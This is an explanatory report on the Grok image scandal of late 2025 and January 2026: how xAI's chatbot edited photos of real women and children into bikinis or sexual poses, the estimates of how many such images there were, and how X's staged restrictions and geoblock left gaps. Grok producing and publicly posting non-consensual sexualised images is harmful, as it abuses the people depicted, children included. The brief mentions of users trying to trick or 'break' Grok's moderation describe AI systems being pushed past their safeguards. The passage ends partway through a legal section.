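# How xAI restricted Grok's editing of photographs of people in January 2026, and how far the restrictions held

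## What could Grok do with people's photographs before the restrictions?

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that can make and edit images, both in its own app and on the social media platform X (formerly Twitter). In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women and some of them children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok's account on X posted the results publicly. Victims protested, several governments opened investigations, and xAI and X restricted the image tools in stages during January. They first limited the tools in one place to paying subscribers, then barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and then blocked such images in places where the law forbids them.

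"Undressing" here means editing a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear naked or in revealing clothing. The result may be a non-consensual intimate image, which is a genuine or fabricated sexual or nude image of a real person, made or shared without their consent. If it shows a child, it may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which in many countries includes AI-made images.

xAI developed Grok, and X Corp. operated X. Both had belonged to one holding company since March 2025, and news reports often describe xAI as the owner of X. Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the parent of that holding company on 2 February 2026. xAI has since changed its name, and SpaceXAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in the version of 12 October, give the legal name as SpaceXAI LLC.

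### The ways to reach the image tools

The fullest chronology of Grok's image tools is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. Grok dates from November 2023 and could first make images in August 2024, using another company's model and only inside X. xAI introduced its own model, Aurora, that December. In March 2025 it added image generation to @Grok, Grok's public account on X, and about a month later users could also tell the account to edit existing pictures. In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face from the original photograph. This change was important for undressing because the face makes the person in the edited image recognisable.

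By the end of 2025 there were three routes to these tools.

| Route | Operator | Who could use it | Who could see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | xAI | Anyone with an X account, by tagging @Grok in a thread | Everyone who could see the thread |
| Grok in X | X Corp. | Anyone with an X account, without tagging @Grok | The user, unless he or she shared a link or posted the image |
| Standalone Grok (the app and Grok.com) | xAI | Anyone with an xAI account | The user, unless he or she shared a link |

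None of the three required payment. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), X had introduced the image features for free, with daily limits, and the standalone app also let people make pictures without a subscription.

When a user tagged @Grok under a stranger's photograph, the edited version appeared in the same thread, where the stranger and everyone else reading it could see it. xAI had not separately assessed the privacy risks of the @Grok account. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the account involved no new processing of data and was only another way to use existing services. The Commissioner accepted the technical point but held that automatic publication changes the effect on the person in the picture, and that the account therefore needed its own assessment.

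xAI did have rules and filters. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of a person's likeness and any sexualisation of children. Software screened both requests and finished images, and xAI also checked images against lists of known CSAM. On the strength of these safeguards it had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fabricated images of people) as a "low" risk. Its assessment did not consider the possibility that a large number of users would try at once.

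### The "Edit image" button and the surge in use

Users could already edit other people's pictures with Grok before December 2025, but that month the function became easier to find. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025), a post on a blog that follows X closely, traces it in the mobile app back to at least April, in a menu that opened only when the user pressed and held an image. In December, an "Edit image" button began to appear on the web version whenever the user moved the mouse over a picture, whoever had posted it. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes how the user typed the change and had the new image in seconds. X did not notify the person whose picture it was or offer a way to opt out. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported a companion button that turned any photo into a short video.

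Clicking the button in X sent users to Grok.com, the standalone Grok site, where the editing took place. They could then download the result or post it on X.

Accounts of these weeks give different starting dates, mainly because they date different events. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada dates the rollout of the button to 23 and 24 December, and PetaPixel reproduces a user's complaint about it from the 24th. Musk then advertised the feature in a post that PetaPixel dates to 25 December and The New York Times' opinion article *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026) dates to 24 December, probably because of time zones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives 29 December, which is the first day of its count and the day when, in this campaign group's view, use of the feature took off.

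Two days later, on 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that interest in the editing tools "exploded" that day. Musk's posts brought many more users to a trend that had already begun. Reporters at The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for undressing requests and found that the first recent success came on 17 December, that requests increased on the 27th and that there were hundreds by the 30th. In a sample that begins on 25 December, the non-profit group AI Forensics found that about half of the @Grok account's images showed people in minimal clothing.

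On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, so his announcement is not evidence that they caused it.

### Two estimates of the number of images

Conger and colleagues took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, all from 1 to 7 January, one to identify images containing women and the other to identify sexual images. They also checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts most likely contained sexualised imagery of women, which would be about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million. This figure assumes that the images from 31 December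 and 8 January, which the reporters did not analyse, were similar to those from the week between.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that it says Grok produced on X from 29 December to 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An AI tool sorted the images with an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were in fact sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. To identify images of children, the researchers used AI to find candidates and then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18.

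The tool classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images, about 65%, as sexualised. The Center's published estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images implies an unrounded total of about 4.62 million images on X, so each image in the sample represents roughly 231. The researchers found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to the published estimate of about 23,000.

The estimate of three million is more precise than the estimate for children. It rests on nearly 13,000 cases in the sample, so chance could move it by only about 30,000 either way (at 95% confidence). Errors by the sorting tool are a bigger concern for that figure, though wrongly flagged and wrongly missed images partly cancel out. The estimate for children rests on 101 cases, and chance alone leaves a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

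Nearly all of the gap between the reporters' figure of 1.8 million and the Center's three million comes from the share of images each counted as sexualised, 41% for the reporters and 65% for the Center. The extra two days explain little, since the totals of 4.4 and 4.6 million are close. The reporters counted only images of women and aimed for a minimum, while the Center also counted men and children and included any photorealistic person in swimwear. The two figures describe largely the same images, so adding them together would count many images twice.

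If both groups counted in the same way, the difference between their totals is the number of images from 29 and 30 December combined, between 130,000 and 220,000. That is well above the daily pace of the preceding week and far below what followed Musk's posts, so both accounts of when use surged have some support.

Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, examined the @Grok account's images over 24 hours in early January and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, the same order of magnitude as the Times estimate, which works out to 200,000 a day, and the Center's, which works out to 273,000. The agreement is useful because the Center is not a neutral source. Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X, and although a court dismissed the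 case, an appeal was pending when the estimate came out. For scale, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fabricated sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

None of this shows how many people Grok undressed without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the requests or the original pictures, so it cannot say how many images began as a photograph of a real person, how many of those people had agreed, or how many of the originals were already sexualised. Some images in its total may show people who do not exist. Conger and colleagues established that the targets included real people, both well-known actresses, musicians and influencers and apparently ordinary users. On 5 January, one woman replied to an altered picture of herself and demanded its immediate deletion.

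In another respect the estimates are too low, because they cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. They leave out images that users made in standalone Grok and kept to themselves or shared elsewhere. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) noted that those images could be far more explicit than anything on the @Grok account. xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it could not reliably count harmful deepfakes from the standalone service.

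### X's first response

The companies say they began to investigate on 28 December and started searching for images that broke their rules, but they said nothing in public for days. Many news reports quoted an apology from the @Grok account for a sexualised image, made on 28 December, of two girls whose ages the account estimated at 12 to 16. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that the chatbot had written the apology because a user asked for it, so it was not a statement by xAI.

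X stated its position on 3 January, starting with a reply from Musk to a user who had defended Grok by comparing it to a pen, which does not decide what its owner writes. Musk said that people who used Grok to create illegal content would face the same result as people who uploaded it. X's safety account quoted him and repeated that they would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". It said that X removes illegal content, including CSAM, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police where necessary. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) records the exchange.

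Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) observed that the statement contained no apology for what Grok had produced and no plan to change it. The statement also covered only illegal content, so it offered little to a woman whom Grok had shown in a bikini by editing her photograph, unless the law where she lived covered such a picture. New terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January, likewise made users responsible for what they created with AI.

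The argument that users are responsible has some merit, since a person requested each of these images. But unlike a pen manufacturer, xAI made the images with its own model and posted them from its own account. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the companies' defence on similar grounds, because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to users as part of a business. The companies still maintained that users bore primary responsibility, and in July 2026 xAI took a Grok user to court, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

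## What did the paid-subscriber limit of 9 January change?

During the night of 8 to 9 January 2026, the @Grok account began answering image requests from people without a paid X plan with a fixed message, "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers," and a link to subscribe. This was the first change to the tools themselves, and it came less than a week after X had told users that they would be held responsible for what they made with Grok. Paid subscribers could still tag the account under a photograph and get an edited version back in the thread.

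### A limit without an announcement

Sources date the change to either 8 or 9 January, mostly because of the time difference between America and Europe. The Daily Herald's *Grok limits image generator after backlash over sexualized AI pictures*, which carries a Washington Post report, and AFP's *Musk's Grok under fire over sexualized images despite new limits* (2026) both date Grok's message about the change to late Thursday, 8 January. Late evening in the United States was already Friday morning in Britain, and the British technology ministry's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (DSIT, 2026), issued on 9 January, refers to changes made "overnight". The Decoder also uses 8 January, while Nolan's Fortune article *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026) dates the message to Friday, 9 January.

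The change is hard to time more exactly because neither company announced it when it happened. Figueiredo (2026), in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, reported it for the legal news service MLex by 09:58 GMT on Friday, so the limit was in place before 5 a.m. in New York. When Nolan asked the companies about it, a representative of X said they were "looking into" the new restrictions, and xAI sent its automatic reply to the press, "Legacy Media Lies".

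Much of the first coverage therefore relied on the chatbot's own message. Figueiredo cited posts from the @Grok account, and Nolan wrote that Grok had "announced" the limit. The account's "apology" a few days earlier had shown that such posts were weak evidence, but reporters could at least test whether the account behaved as the message described. Sriram and Jourdan (2026), in *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users*, report that a Reuters reporter without a subscription asked the account to show him in a bikini and received only the message about subscribers.

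The message was misleading because it named no product, so a reader would naturally take the limit to cover all of Grok. AP's *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that Grok was preventing most users from generating or editing any images. By Friday afternoon, AP had found that people without a subscription could still edit images in the standalone app and on the website, according to Face2Face Africa. X first set out the limit in its own statement on 14 January.

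### What free users could still do

The limit worked as described on the @Grok account. Posts that BBC journalists saw suggested that only accounts with a blue tick, which X reserves for paid subscribers, were still getting edits, according to Capital Business' *Elon Musk's Grok AI image editing limited to paid X users* (2026), a copy of the BBC's report. A subscription cost $8 a month. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "leaky" and pointed out that the pictures subscribers ordered from @Grok still appeared in the feeds of people who didn't pay.

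Gold (2026), in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*, reported for CNN that any user could still alter a picture on X with Grok through the "Edit image" button. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* (2026) found the same and added that the user could then post the result. A free user could therefore still post an undressed picture of someone on X, but only from their own account.

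Standalone Grok did not change either. Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the app still made images without a subscription, and Gold found that free users could make videos too. Jess Davies, a British women's rights campaigner, had been digitally undressed by an X user with Grok after she posted a picture on New Year's Eve. On Friday morning she tried the app with a photograph of herself. It returned an image of her in a bikini and, she told The Washington Post, added nudity that she had not asked for. Her test concerns the app's filters more than its price. It shows that a person's face and a request for revealing clothing were still enough to get a sexualised picture.

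| Route | Free users after the change | Paid subscribers after the change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | No images, only an invitation to subscribe | Could edit, with the result posted in the thread | Sriram and Jourdan; Capital Business; 404 Media |
| Grok in X | Could edit and then post the result themselves | The same | Gold; NewsNation |
| Standalone Grok | Could edit, with nothing posted automatically | The same | Bloomberg; Gold; Capital Business |

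APH Networks' *X Turns Off Grok's Public AI Image Maker For Most Users*, which reproduces a PCMag report, says that people could still make images without paying, but Grok no longer posted the results publicly for them. This was a real gain for anyone whose photograph was on X, since a stranger without a subscription could no longer have Grok reply to it with an undressed version.

The gain had a drawback, because edits made outside public threads are harder for outsiders to see. When a request and its result appear in a public thread, the victim can report them and researchers can count them. An edit made in the app leaves no public trace unless someone shares it, and the person in the photograph may never learn of it.

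There is some evidence that serious abuse was already happening in private. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, that people had used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. It also quotes a member of a Telegram group for sexual deepfakes who complained that requests under women's posts would spoil Grok for everyone and belonged in private groups. The limit did not affect users like this one.

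The limit did not affect pictures that already existed. On 7 January, an immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, and X users had Grok edit a photograph of her body to show her in a bikini. AFP found such images still circulating on X and other platforms on Friday.

### Does payment make abusers accountable?

One argument for the limit is that subscribers have given X a name and payment details, so in theory, as Nolan notes, the company or the police can trace anyone who misuses the tool. X made a similar argument when it repeated the limit on 14 January and called it an "extra layer of protection", according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

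A second argument is that fewer people could now have such images posted in public. Nolan reports that Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from the @Grok account, while the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Researchers attributed Grok's scale to its built-in distribution on X, so closing that channel to most users could make a large difference. Some critics partly agreed. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, said the limit might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability". Karen Middleton, who studies social media and marketing at the University of Portsmouth, thought it might reduce casual misuse.

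Early evidence suggests that the limit reduced the number of explicit deepfakes, though the size of the drop is unclear. AP saw a "noticeable decline" on the first day but gave no count, and it noted that Grok's subscriber numbers are not public. AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January fewer than 10% of the @Grok account's images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half at the turn of the year. The limit alone does not easily explain that fall. It reduced the number of people who could ask for images, but if subscribers had asked for the same things as everyone else, the share would have stayed near half even as the total dropped. AI Forensics inferred that some safeguards had taken effect on X. Another possibility is that subscribers became more careful once they knew that X could identify them. That would be a benefit of the limit, but no one has tested this explanation.

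Even if the limit had removed 90% of the images that Oh counted, about 670 an hour would have remained, more than eight times the average for the other sites.

The argument that identifying users would deter them is weaker. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. He added that identification helps only after Grok has made the image, and that a payment rule doesn't change the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts that had targeted her were already verified. This is her impression, not a count, but it suggests that some users were not deterred by having their payment details on file. She also said that X removed her own paid status, without notice or a refund, after she complained publicly about the images.

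Being able to trace users helps only if someone investigates them. St. Clair objected that the limit left victims to report each case and the police to find each offender, and Pickering said that conviction rates for intimate image abuse were "woefully low". In Britain, sharing a non-consensual intimate image was already a crime on 9 January, but the offence of creating or requesting one was not yet in force. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, announced three days later that it would soon come into force.

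The limit also required payment details, which could identify users, for requests to the @Grok account, where users' account names were already public. Standalone Grok, where requests were private, remained free, so someone who wanted to avoid being identified could keep using it. xAI did not require payment there until later.

### The charge that X was selling abuse

Most critics had a simpler objection, that X was charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the change "not a solution" and said that it turned a feature for making unlawful images into "a premium service". Kendall called it an insult on 9 January and told MPs on 12 January that it was "monetising abuse" (Kendall, 2026, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*). Refuge used almost the same words. UltraViolet (2026), an American women's group,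 said that the companies had made a tool of mass sexual abuse into "a special perk for paid users". Davies found it offensive to victims that X could make money from this at all.

The critics' charge, taken literally, fits only some of the facts. Paid plans existed before January and included other benefits, such as higher limits on use of the chatbot, and none of these critics offered figures for new subscriptions. Free users could still undress people in photographs by two other routes, so that ability did not require a subscription. A subscription now bought the ability to have Grok reply publicly under a stranger's photograph with the altered picture. This was narrower than what the critics described, but it was the feature that had exposed victims to everyone reading the thread.

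The companies had shown that they could switch off image editing on the @Grok account for most users overnight, but they left it on for subscribers, so Kendall's objection does not depend on how much X earned. Ajder called the approach "a blunt instrument". The limit made no distinction between kinds of picture, so free users could no longer ask the account for a drawing of a cat, while subscribers could still ask it to undress a colleague.

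Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who works on image-based abuse, suggested two motives for the paid-subscriber limit. She told The Washington Post that X might be using the crisis to sell subscriptions. She told the BBC that Musk had withdrawn the tool from most users in protest, so that he could claim regulation was stifling people's use of the technology, when it required only precautions against harm. Neither motive is confirmed, because the companies gave no reason at the time.

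In the United States, three Democratic senators wrote to Apple and Google on 9 January and asked them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. In the press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, their complaint is about the images themselves, and they want the apps removed until Musk deals with the images. The European Commission also treated payment as irrelevant. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission did not want to see such images, "paid subscription or non-paid subscription", and that platforms should design their systems to be unable to generate them.

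Starmer was still criticising the limit on 14 January, when he told the House of Commons that the decision to make the tool a premium service was "horrific". In the same answer, he said he had heard that morning that X was taking further action (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

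## What did X promise on 14 January?

On the evening of Wednesday, 14 January 2026, X's safety account announced what the company had changed in Grok and made three promises. The @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Only paid subscribers could use the account to make or edit images. Where pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear are illegal, X would apply a geoblock, which restricts users based on the country they appear to be in. These promises covered different products, and X did not mention standalone Grok in any of them.

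### The day of the announcement

Grok's behaviour had changed before X's announcement. The Telegraph reported on 13 January that Grok had begun to censor its replies to requests for bikini pictures. The changes X announced the next day matched that report, according to Peters (2026) in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*. The timing supports AI Forensics' inference that new safeguards, and not just the subscriber limit, had made revealing images rarer on the @Grok account by then.

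Around midday in London on 14 January, Starmer told MPs he had been informed that X was acting to ensure "full compliance with UK law". He said this was welcome if true, but that the government would not back down. His spokesperson called it a "qualified welcome", based on media reports. X did not publish its statement until about eleven hours later, just before 6 p.m. in New York, according to The AI Track's *X Moves to Block Grok After Sexualised AI Images* (2026).

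Hours before the statement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into sexually explicit material made with Grok without the consent of the people shown. The state said the material was being used to harass women and girls, according to an AP report carried by PBS. Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation two days earlier.

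### The block on editing photographs

X wrote that it had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from allowing edits of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block applied to all users, including paid subscribers, and X did not limit it to particular countries. For the @Grok account, this answered the main objection to the subscriber limit, because paying users were no longer supposed to be able to get an undressed picture of a stranger. Subscribers could still edit photographs of people, for example to change the colour of their hair or clothes, according to *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, an article in the advertising trade magazine Campaign.

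X mentioned only editing here, and only by the @Grok account. The block therefore did not clearly cover a new picture of a famous actress made from a written description. X also mentioned only images, although Grok could already turn a photograph into a short video. X did not define "revealing" beyond giving bikinis as an example. News reports sensibly took the sentence to mean revealing clothing in the finished picture, although read literally it could also refer to photographs in which the person already wears a bikini.

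The same reports differed on how much of Grok the block covered. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) opened with the broadest version, saying xAI was disabling people's ability to create such images with the chatbot. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok can no longer undress images of real people* (2026), a CNN story, described a change on the X platform, and The Washington Times (2026) described a change to "the X version" of Grok. Huo, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, came closest to X's wording on this point, describing a bar on publicly tagging Grok to make such pictures.

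### The subscriber limit and the geoblock

X wrote that image creation and editing were "now" for paid subscribers only, but that limit had been in force since 9 January. It covered both creation and editing, again only through the @Grok account, and X named no country for it. Free users could still reach the image generator through the Grok tab on X's website and in its mobile app, as a reporter did for Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*. The limit was easy to misread, and one news report, *X says Grok will no longer edit images of real people*, wrongly said that xAI was putting all of Grok's image features behind its paywall.

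Under a separate heading, "Geoblock update", X wrote that it now blocked all users from generating pictures of real people in swimwear, underwear or similar clothing, but only in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X did not list the countries. The geoblock was the only promised restriction that covered Grok in X as well as the @Grok account.

The two blocks seemed to overlap, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found it unclear what X was preventing. If Grok no longer put real people into bikinis anywhere, a geoblock on bikini pictures would be redundant. But X's wording can be read to mean that the edit block covered only edits made through the @Grok account, while the geoblock also covered new images and Grok in X, but only in countries where such pictures were illegal. On this reading, someone in another country could still use Grok in X to undress a person in a photograph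 and then post the picture.

Even where the geoblock applied, it was unclear whether it covered edits. X used the word "generate", which can include editing, and Campaign described the geoblock as a limit on editing. But X had listed "image creation" and editing separately when it set out the subscriber limit. If "generate" meant only creating new pictures, X had promised nothing about edits made with Grok in X, in any country.

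X's promises did not mention the "Edit image" button either, so readers could not tell whether an edit started on X but made on Grok.com counted as Grok in X or as standalone Grok.

| Promise | Act | Users | Countries | @Grok account | Grok in X | Standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit block | Editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing | All | No limit stated | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
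| Subscriber limit | Creating or editing any image | Paid subscribers only | No limit stated | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Geoblock | "Generating" images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar; editing not named | All | Only where illegal | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |

The condition "where it's illegal" was a problem in Ireland, where sharing a sexual image of an adult without consent was a crime but generating one apparently was not. RTÉ's *Elon Musk and the issue with his Grok-blocking tweaks* (2026) reported that some people called the wording a "get out clause". Alan Kelly, chair of the Irish parliament's media committee, told The Journal that the statement was "not worth the paper it's written on".

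X also repeated that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content", and that it removed "high-priority" material that broke its rules, giving CSAM and non-consensual nudity as examples. A picture that Grok had edited to show a woman in a bikini fits neither example, so X did not clearly promise to remove such pictures already on the platform.

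### How X described the scope afterwards

Reports give three versions of X's wording for the edit block. On 26 January, CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) quoted X as having blocked such edits by the "[@]Grok account on X globally". When the statement came out, Peters and the German broadcaster DW quoted it without the words "on X globally". The AP report on PBS has a third version, which lists underwear and "other revealing attire" as well as bikinis. X may have revised its post, but none of these reports gives a date for a change.

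Some early coverage, including the AI Track summary, described the edit block as applying only where the law prohibited such images, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, took it to apply in any jurisdiction. The word "globally" in the later version supports the newsletter's reading. That version still names only the @Grok account, so it did not extend the promise to Grok in X or standalone Grok.

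X's representatives described the measures more broadly to reporters and ministers than the published text did. Jonathan Lewis, X's managing director in the UK, told Campaign that "the X platform" no longer allowed edits that put real people in revealing clothing, a phrase that would include Grok in X. Campaign added that this did not apply to the standalone app, but reported that the geoblock would cover all Grok products, including the app, in countries where such edits are illegal. This contradicts X's published text, which limited the geoblock to the @Grok account and Grok in X.

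An X spokesperson made a similar but vaguer remark in WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, saying they understood the geoblock to apply to "both its app and website". The article is largely about standalone Grok, so this seems to mean the Grok app and Grok.com, which would agree with Campaign. But it could also mean X's own app and website, which would add nothing to the statement. The remark is weak evidence either way, because the spokesperson reported only an understanding and xAI, which ran standalone Grok, did not immediately answer WIRED's questions.

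On 16 January, X executives met Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister of state responsible for AI. In the Irish government's *Statement following meeting with X regarding AI generated explicit images*, Smyth said X had told her that Grok "as integrated on the X platform" could no longer remove or reduce clothing on people anywhere in the world. This replaced a restriction that had applied only in certain countries. Smyth said that standalone Grok remained a concern.

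X then told Smyth and Irish regulators in writing that it had switched the function off "globally" on 20 January, according to The Journal's *Social media firms criticise X for snubbing Oireachtas Committee on online safety*. That date is four days after Smyth had heard that the measures were already in place. In a letter dated 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that worldwide safeguards had applied since "at least 20 January", which allows for an earlier start but does not confirm one. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes the letter, which was sent to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation against online sexual abuse that had sued the companies.

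Sherlock's *Niamh Smyth says ‘she does not trust X’* reports that Paul Murphy, an opposition member of the Irish parliament, questioned Smyth at a committee hearing on 27 January. He pointed out that the worldwide assurance contradicted the words "in those jurisdictions" in X's statement. He also told her that someone in his office had just used Grok in X, with his consent, to make an undressed picture of him. Smyth said she had not checked the assurance herself because she had closed her X account.

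The lawyers' letter of March also widened the list of products. It covered the @Grok account, Grok in X and now the chatbot on Grok.com. It still left out the standalone Grok app, and the Amsterdam court remarked that it was unclear why. Campaign had reported in January that the geoblock would cover the app. If the letter was accurate, the companies had by then gone well beyond the promises of 14 January, and the geoblock for bikini pictures had become largely redundant on the products it covered. But X had not said so in its published statement, the only one of these descriptions addressed to all its users.

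### Musk's defence

Musk at first treated the threats from governments as an effort to censor X. On 14 January he defended Grok in more detail. Newswav's *X is acting to comply with UK law, Keir Starmer tells MPs* quotes him as writing that he was not aware of "any naked underage images generated by Grok". This covers only what he knew, and only nudity, so it leaves out pictures of children in underwear or swimwear, which are among those the Center for Countering Digital Hate later counted as sexualised. The same day, senior Irish police officers told a parliamentary committee that they were investigating 200 reports of suspected CSAM made with Grok. The companies' lawyers later wrote that xAI had strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children on or around 4 January, ten days before Musk's post.

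Musk also claimed that Grok would "refuse to produce anything illegal", because its "operating principle" was to obey the laws of each country or state. Like the geoblock, this promise does not cover places where it is legal to undress people in images. Of X's two blocks, only the edit block went beyond what the law required. Musk did not explain how Grok would determine which law applied to a request, or what it would do when the person in the photograph lived under a stricter law than the user.

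Two days later, X admitted to Smyth that content on its platform since 24 December had broken Irish law, according to her account in The Irish Times' *‘Concerns remain’ around Grok despite X’s assurances, says Minister* (2026). She said X took responsibility for spreading the material but not for creating it. That distinction could reconcile the admission with Musk's claim, because the crime in Ireland was sharing the material. But it is hard to apply to the @Grok account, which both made and posted the pictures.

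Musk blamed the failures on "user requests" and on occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, meaning attempts to trick a model into doing what its makers have forbidden. If that happened, he wrote, "we fix the bug immediately". Some users do try to trick Grok, but that does not explain the bikini edits of adults that had filled X since December, because X had announced no block on them for users to get around until the middle of January. Musk had shared one of himself. Smyth told the committee she was uncomfortable with X's talk of "bad actors" and "user manipulation", because a company of that size had the money and the designers to build the tool differently.

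He also asked on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation". Several people replied with pictures or videos that appeared to show nudity or undressing. Their replies do not establish which product they had used or whether the pictures showed real people.

Last, Musk wrote that with the adult-content setting on, Grok was "supposed" to permit "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in line with R-rated films on Apple TV. (In the United States, an R rating means that viewers under 17 need an adult with them.) He called this the "de facto standard in America" and said that the rule would vary with the law elsewhere.

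This limits how much Grok may show of invented adults and rules out nudity of real ones. It leaves open whether Grok may put a real person in a bikini, which is not nudity. It also depends on Grok telling real people from imaginary ones, and Musk did not say how it would do that. There was reason to ask, because within days of xAI introducing a "spicy" mode for Grok's images and videos in August 2025, reports appeared that it could depict the singer Taylor Swift undressing.

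## Where was the editing illegal, and what can a geoblock do?

X's geoblock depended on where a user was, which X could estimate fairly easily, and on what the law there prohibited, which was harder to determine. In mid-January 2026, some countries punished people for sharing a fabricated intimate image but not for making one, and laws written for nudity often didn't cover a picture of an adult in a bikini.

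### How a geoblock works

To apply a geoblock, a service looks up the user's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, in a database that matches ranges of addresses to countries. The result is usually right for a country but less reliable for a state or city. Company networks, roaming phones and privacy services can make a user appear to be elsewhere, so some services also check the country of the account's phone number or payment card. X did not say which method it used.

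A geoblock applies an extra rule when the user appears to be in a listed country. Grok's rule was to refuse requests for pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear. The user's location determines only whether the rule applies, so software still has to recognise that a request is for such a picture and that the person in it is real.

X also cannot tell from a user's location where the person in the photograph lives or where people will see the result. Suppose a woman in Manchester posts an ordinary photograph of herself. A man in the United States uses Grok in X to show her in underwear and then posts the picture, and one of her colleagues sees it in Dublin. Both England and Ireland have laws against sharing such a picture without consent, but American federal law does not cover it. The geoblock depends only on the man's location, so it would let him make the picture. If the man were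 in Manchester and the woman in the United States, a geoblock that included Britain would stop him, even if she had asked him to make the edit.

X could separately hide the finished post from users in Ireland, but it did not promise this on 14 January, and the picture would remain visible everywhere else. Only a rule that applies to users everywhere avoids the problem. Victims' place of residence later became an issue in the Dutch case against the companies.

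### England and Wales

The United Kingdom has no single criminal law on intimate images, because Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own rules. In England and Wales, sharing an intimate picture of someone without their consent has been an offence since 31 January 2024, even if the person who shares it does not mean to cause distress. Peykova (2026), in *Grok around and find out. Or not*, a barrister's analysis of the law, explains that the offence covers photographs altered with Grok.

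The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* treats a picture as intimate if it shows a sexual act or exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. These body parts count as exposed even if they are covered only by underwear or are visible through wet or transparent clothing. But the definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public".

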